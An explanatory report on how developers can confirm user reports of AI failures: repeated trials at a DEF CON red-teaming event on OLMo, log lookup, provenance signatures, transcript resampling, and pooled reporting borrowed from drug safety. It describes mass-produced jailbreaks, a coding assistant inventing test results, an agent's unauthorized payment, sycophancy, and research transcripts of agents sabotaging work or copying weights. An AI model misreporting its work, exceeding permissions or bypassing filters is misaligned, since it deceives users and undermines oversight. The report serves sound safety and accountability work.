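| Repeated trials | A record of many runs, good and bad | Checks the record and judges whether the failure rate matters | How often the failure occurs in the tested setup |
| Log lookup | A code that identifies the session | Finds its own record of the session | That the model produced the output |
| Resampling from a transcript | The conversation, or permission to retrieve it | Restores it to a point before the failure and generates the next step many times | How often the failure follows from that point |
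| Pooled reports | A short account of one experience | Counts similar reports across products and over time | That one product attracts unusually many reports of one kind |

### Repeated trials at DEF CON

A reporter can run a test many times before filing and send the developer every result, including those that went well. Organizers tried this in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

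The exercise tested the procedure that Cattell and colleagues had proposed, so participants had to show that OLMo's behavior fell outside its documented intent and scope. The organizers deliberately wrote documentation that overstated what the model could do. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies safety, judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

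The organizers' software logged every prompt and every answer, so someone who tried a prompt a hundred times and got one bad answer couldn't present that answer as typical. The panel could also check the logs instead of trusting screenshots. In several cases, panel members spot-checked the data and found that it didn't support the report's argument.

At first the panel turned down reports based on a single prompt, because one bad answer might be due to chance. This frustrated participants, many of whom were used to security work, where one working attack is enough. During the first day the panel set payments of $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure.

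Participants then mass-produced single-prompt jailbreaks and submitted them for $50 each. The panel stopped paying for these at the end of the first day. After that, anyone with a jailbreak had to show a more general failure and try for the $500 award.

One security engineer objected first to the refusal of single examples and later to the new rule on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations. He earned $2,350 overall, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments and would not have earned the larger awards without the stricter rule. They recommend that developers look mainly for systematic failures but keep a limited reward for single examples.

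Another participant noticed that the documentation seemed to allow using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave it, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the documentation to exclude this use. The failure was easy to demonstrate because it happened whenever someone asked for legal advice.

### Why a systematic failure can still be too rare to show

A rule that requires failures to be systematic is meant to exclude stray errors, but it also excludes rare failures with a real and lasting cause. The number of trials a reporter needs depends on how far the true failure rate is from the documented rate.

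Suppose a safety filter is documented as missing 5% of harmful requests but really misses half. Five trials will usually be enough to show the discrepancy, because two or more misses would occur about 2% of the time at the documented rate and 81% of the time at the true rate.

Suppose the documentation says that a coding assistant misreports its tests in 0.5% of sessions, but the true figure is 1%. The reporter would need about 1,800 sessions for a similar chance of showing that the documentation is wrong. Reading the results at one minute per session would take 30 hours, too long for an exercise that lasted two days. If the documentation said that the assistant never misreports its tests, one logged failure would contradict it.

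Judging the results was already a problem at DEF CON. The software gave participants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, and automated scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable improvement the organizers could make.

A developer can ask reporters to state the failure rate they found instead of setting a minimum rate. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, called in 2025 for reports about a model's outputs to say how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts. A triager who reads "3 failures in 1,000 runs" knows that ten clean runs would be unsurprising and can decide whether a 0.3% failure rate is acceptable for that kind of harm.

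This is little help to someone who saw a failure once in ordinary use. If a customer remembers one invented test report in about 300 sessions, the estimated rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because customers who see no failures don't write in.

Repeated trials shift most of the burden to the reporter, who has to pay for the runs and may need software to automate them. Longpre and Appel note that developers' terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", which could put a careful reporter at legal risk. They want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules.

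The result also applies only to the setup the reporter tested. While processing the DEF CON reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the software only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. The participants had measured real failures, but a stricter connection between the same two models might have prevented many of them.

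### Looking up the session

A developer that keeps logs can often confirm a failure without running the model. Its software gives each conversation a session identifier or each request a request identifier. The reporter sends the identifier, and the triager finds the matching record.

For the coding assistant, the record should contain the commands the agent ran as well as its final summary. If the agent claimed in its summary that 14 tests passed but the log contains no test command, the misbehavior report is correct. The triager can confirm this in one lookup, however often the failure occurs. OpenAI confirmed its agent's unauthorized cryptocurrency payment in much the same way.

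The log may also help engineers find the cause, because it can include things the user never saw, such as the system prompt, the model version and tool results. But engineers can't tell from one log how often the failure happens or whether a repair has worked.

Longpre and colleagues included a place for this code in FLARE-AI, the reporting form they designed after surveying the existing ones. They list six required items:

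- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

Contact details are optional, so the identifier doesn't have to reveal who the reporter is. Reporters can also add a session identifier, steps to reproduce the failure, statistics from repeated tests, and files as evidence. The form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the answers to the opening questions.

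Someone who saw a failure once can therefore complete the form without claiming they can repeat it. FLARE-AI can send the finished report to several developers and public databases, or reporters can download it and send it themselves. Recipients still apply their own rules, so a developer that requires reproduction can close the report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage.

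Several developers said that a text box for the session identifier was not enough and suggested, for example, a link that the product generates automatically. Such a link would help ordinary users, who may not know that the identifier exists. Google's feedback button already does something similar by recording the user's context and model version.

### Limits of the developer's logs

A log is useful only while the developer still has it. If the assistant never ran its tests, the customer may not find out until the feature breaks months later, and by then the developer may have deleted the log. Developers could reduce this problem by saving a copy of the session, with the user's permission, on the day a report arrives, and by telling users how long they have to file one.

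Some existing records may be off limits. Cursor's staff asked the user who complained about false claims to provide a request ID with privacy mode off. Williams and colleagues left temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic out of their study of ChatGPT conversations. These protections are sensible, but because of them a developer may find it harder to examine failures in a company's confidential work than failures in a consumer's chat.

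A session code also lets the triager see everything private in the session, and it makes anonymous reporting difficult because the developer can trace it to the user's account.

The reporter also has to trust the developer's answer. If the developer replies that it found no such output, the reporter can't tell whether the log is missing, the triager looked in the wrong place, or the developer doesn't want to admit the failure. An independent panel with access to the records, like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed reports, could settle this.

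### Proving where a text came from

A journalist or regulator who can't see the developer's logs needs another way to check that a model produced the text. The simplest is a link to the chat on the developer's website, which a user can't edit as easily as a screenshot. But the developer can delete the page, and many agent products don't offer these links.

A digital signature would be more durable. The developer's software would compute a short code, called a hash, from the prompt, answer, model version and time, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, and changing a single word would make the check fail. The developer could also include a hash of the hidden system prompt, which would let it show the prompt to an auditor later and prove that the text was unchanged.

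Signatures take little computation, but the developer has to choose to provide them before the failure occurs. Some methods work without the developer's cooperation. In one, an independent notary holds part of the encryption key while the user's computer communicates with the developer's website. The user can then prove that the text came from that website, because neither the user nor the notary could have forged the encrypted exchange alone. The proof doesn't identify which model produced the text.

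Watermarks provide weaker evidence. A developer adds one by slightly changing how its software chooses tokens, which creates a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. A watermark can show that a long passage probably came from the company's model, but a sentence such as "all 14 tests pass" has too few tokens for a reliable result. A watermark also doesn't show what the user asked for, so a user could ask the assistant to write a fictional test report and then present the watermarked answer as evidence that the assistant lied.

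If a model's weights are public, a third party can rerun it with the same context, settings and random seed. This works well when the reporter controlled the original setup and recorded all of it. For closed models, cryptographers have designed ways to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights without revealing those weights. Generating such a proof takes much more computation than generating the output.

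Even perfect proof that an answer came from the model doesn't show how many times the reporter tried before getting it. The DEF CON organizers avoided this problem by logging every attempt.

### Resampling from a transcript

Once a developer has a genuine transcript, it can find out how often the failure follows from the same history. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the session to a point just before the failure, including the system prompt, files and tool results that the model had then.
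2. Load the same model version with the same settings.
3. Generate the next step many times, with new random choices each time.
4. Mark each result as a failure or not, using a rule written in advance.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of results.

If 14 of 200 continuations contain invented test results, the estimated failure rate from that point is 7%, and the plausible range is about 4% to 11%. Engineers can repeat the test after a fix. If none of 200 new continuations fails, the rate is probably below 1.5%, which is a clear improvement.

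They can also look for the cause by restoring the session to earlier and earlier points. If the assistant invents results in half of the continuations from the last message but almost never in those from the twentieth, something between those two messages probably contributes to the behavior. This takes far fewer runs than restarting a long conversation, such as the 40-turn example, and hoping that it reaches the same state.

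The starting point can distort the result. If the restored text already includes the first words of the false claim, nearly every continuation will complete it. A high failure rate from one unusual history also doesn't mean that many users are affected.

A reporter who supplies the transcript could have rewritten the assistant's earlier messages to make misbehavior more likely. Resampling would then measure the failure rate of a conversation that never took place. The developer can prevent this by retrieving the transcript from its own logs.

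### What OpenAI learned from resampling

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest test of resampling discussed here, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast a new model's misbehavior after release, they took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

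When the rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, resampling was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. These figures measure the accuracy of forecasts across many conversations, not the accuracy of checking a single report.

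In a part of the study closer to triage, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in the live product. The model and the history were unchanged, so the rates should have been about the same. For some kinds of misbehavior they differed considerably, because the test setup didn't fully match the product. These mismatches caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Without them, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking.

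The researchers suspect that the main reason was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. A triager with the right model and transcript can still get the wrong failure rate. A developer would be sensible to check its setup on common failures with known rates before using it to reject a report of a rare failure.

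A newer model may also respond differently to a history it did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write realistic transcripts of agents doing serious harm, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. They cut each transcript before one of the later harmful steps and gave the remaining part to another model as if it were that model's own history. Recent models avoided continuing the misbehavior much more often than older ones, though they rarely commented on the earlier steps.

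This could mislead a triager who restores an old transcript in a new model. The new model may decline to continue another model's misconduct and still be capable of starting its own. The effect should be smaller when the triager uses the model that wrote the transcript, and even smaller for mild failures such as an overconfident summary, but the experiment tested neither case.

Agent sessions are harder to rerun safely than chats. If a session included refunds or deleted files, rerunning it on live systems could repeat the damage, so the developer has to simulate the tools or restore a copy of the environment.

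### Resampling by outsiders

Outsiders can resample freely from models with public weights. With a closed model, they can often send their own conversation back through the API and request many continuations, but they usually lack the app's system prompt, the user's stored memories and the model's hidden reasoning. Misbehavior in these continuations is still useful evidence, but its absence may only reflect the missing context.

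Williams and colleagues also tested whether researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with participants' consent. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. In 63.9% of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

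When the graders couldn't see the models' reasoning, as outsiders can't, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside group could therefore use public conversations to roughly estimate how common a known kind of failure is, but not to confirm that one customer's coding assistant lied on a particular day.

### How drug regulators use single reports

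Drug regulators have long dealt with events that nobody can ethically repeat. If a patient's liver fails after taking a new medicine, the doctor can't give it to the patient again to see whether the liver fails again. Regulators therefore accept the report and look for similar ones.

According to Qinecsa's *PV Glossary*, a drug safety report needs only a reporter, a product, a patient and an event. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns readers of its database that it has not verified the reports and that something other than the drug, such as the patient's illness, may have caused an event.

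To find patterns, regulators calculate whether one product has an unusually large share of reports about one event. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, does this with four counts:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports linking the product to the event, and *b* is the number of reports linking the product to any other event. *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for all other products. The following invented example applies the method to coding assistants.

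| | Invented test results | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other assistants | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Invented test results make up 6% of the reports about Assistant A and 1% of those about the others, so the PRR is 6. Assistant A has 12 such reports out of 200, and would have about 2 if its rate matched that of the others.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common set of thresholds for taking a closer look: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. For Assistant A, it is about 35. Assistant A easily meets the thresholds, even if none of the 12 users could reproduce the failure.

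Passing the thresholds doesn't prove that a product caused the event, so drug safety specialists then read the individual reports and look for other evidence. A developer could check whether the 12 users had the same model version or the same kind of test file, look up their sessions, and resample from the most informative ones.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped establish that the higher risk was limited to younger men. The paper suggests that an earlier breakdown by age and sex could have revealed this.

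The statistical method has a mixed record. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that the European Medicines Agency tested such a method on its own database. The method could have detected safety problems earlier in about 54% of the cases where an important side effect turned up. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of signals from this kind of analysis. A developer that adopted the method would still need people to investigate the results.

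### Pooling reports about AI

Dai and colleagues propose similar reporting systems for AI. Members of the public would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, and an organization would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern appeared. People could include a transcript if they had one, but could also file a report without enough information to reproduce the problem.

The organization could be the developer, a business that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator. A developer could withdraw a faulty update immediately but might ignore embarrassing results. An outside body could publish them, but it could not change the model and might struggle to fund its work.

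Dai and colleagues' 2026 version says that, to their knowledge, no such public system is in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases cover separate events across many systems, so they are poorly suited to measuring changes in a single system. Some of the researchers have tried the approach on a smaller scale with clinicians' comments on an AI product that writes medical notes. They grouped the comments by subject and found recurring errors that could affect patient safety.

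Collecting reports isn't enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the relevant bank, which must respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. An AI developer could make the same mistake by answering every user without ever counting the reports.

Users of X informally pooled evidence of GPT-4o's sycophancy after an update in April 2025. Many people posted similar examples, others shared them, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Dai and colleagues argue that sycophancy was unusually suited to this because it affected many users and made for funny or alarming posts. A false report of test results that affects a few programmers would attract much less attention, so a system that counts ordinary reports could be more useful in such cases.

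A pooled system for AI would also have to work quickly. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that validation studies have looked at monthly reviews, with more frequent reviews for cases such as intensive vaccination campaigns. The sycophantic update lasted less than a week. A monthly total could mix reports about two or three versions of a model and hide a failure that affected only one.

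### Unknown usage and shared faults

A count of reports doesn't give a failure rate. Assistant A's 12 reports could come from 10,000 sessions or 10 million, and an outside organization usually won't know which. The FDA likewise warns that its own database can't show how often a side effect occurs. Developers know how many sessions they serve and could publish the figure for each model version. That would give reports per session, but the failure rate would remain uncertain because many users never notice or report a failure.

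The PRR avoids part of this problem by comparing shares of reports. A product with ten times as many users may receive ten times as many reports of every kind, which leaves its PRR unchanged. But the PRR also depends on complaints unrelated to the failure. Suppose engineers fix a common crash in Assistant A, and its other complaints fall from 188 to 48. The 12 reports of invented results are now 20% of its total, so the PRR rises from 6 to 20, although the assistant invents results as often as before.

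The method also assumes that most products in the comparison don't cause the event. This is reasonable for a database of thousands of different medicines but less so for coding assistants, many of which may use the same underlying model. If that model invents test results in every assistant, each will have a similar share of such reports and a PRR near 1. Comparing the model with its previous version, or looking for a sudden rise in the total number of these reports, would be more likely to reveal the fault.

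### Coordinated false reports

Because a pooled system accepts unconfirmed reports, it is easy to manipulate. Suppose another assistant has 200 reports, of which 2 concern invented test results, the same 1% share as its competitors. Twenty people who dislike the company then each falsely report the same problem. The assistant now has 22 reports of invented test results out of 220, or 10%, and a PRR of about 10. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product, as a reason to take this risk seriously.

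Organized reporting can distort the numbers even if the reports are honest. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined FDA reports of bone death in parts of the body other than the jaw. For the antiviral drug tenofovir disoproxil, a ratio similar to the PRR was 157.9 across all reports. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 reports about the drug and this condition. In reports from health professionals alone, the ratio was 6.3, which still suggests a possible but much weaker link. The lawyers' clients may have had the condition, so the gap between the two ratios isn't evidence of fraud.

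News coverage can have the same effect without anyone coordinating the reports, because people who read about a failure are more likely to notice and report it. The European Medicines Agency lists publicity and duplicate reports among the reasons the number of reports about a medicine can rise even when the medicine has not become more dangerous.

An AI developer may be able to check a report against a record of the event itself, which drug regulators mostly can't do. It could compare reports that have a confirmed session with those that don't, much as the drug researchers separated health professionals' reports from the rest. It could also check only a random sample. If 1,000 reports arrive in a week and the developer finds the claimed failure in 3 of 50 sampled, that would suggest about 60 of the 1,000 are genuine, with a plausible range of roughly 13 to 165. An outside organization would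 need access to the developer's logs to run the same check.
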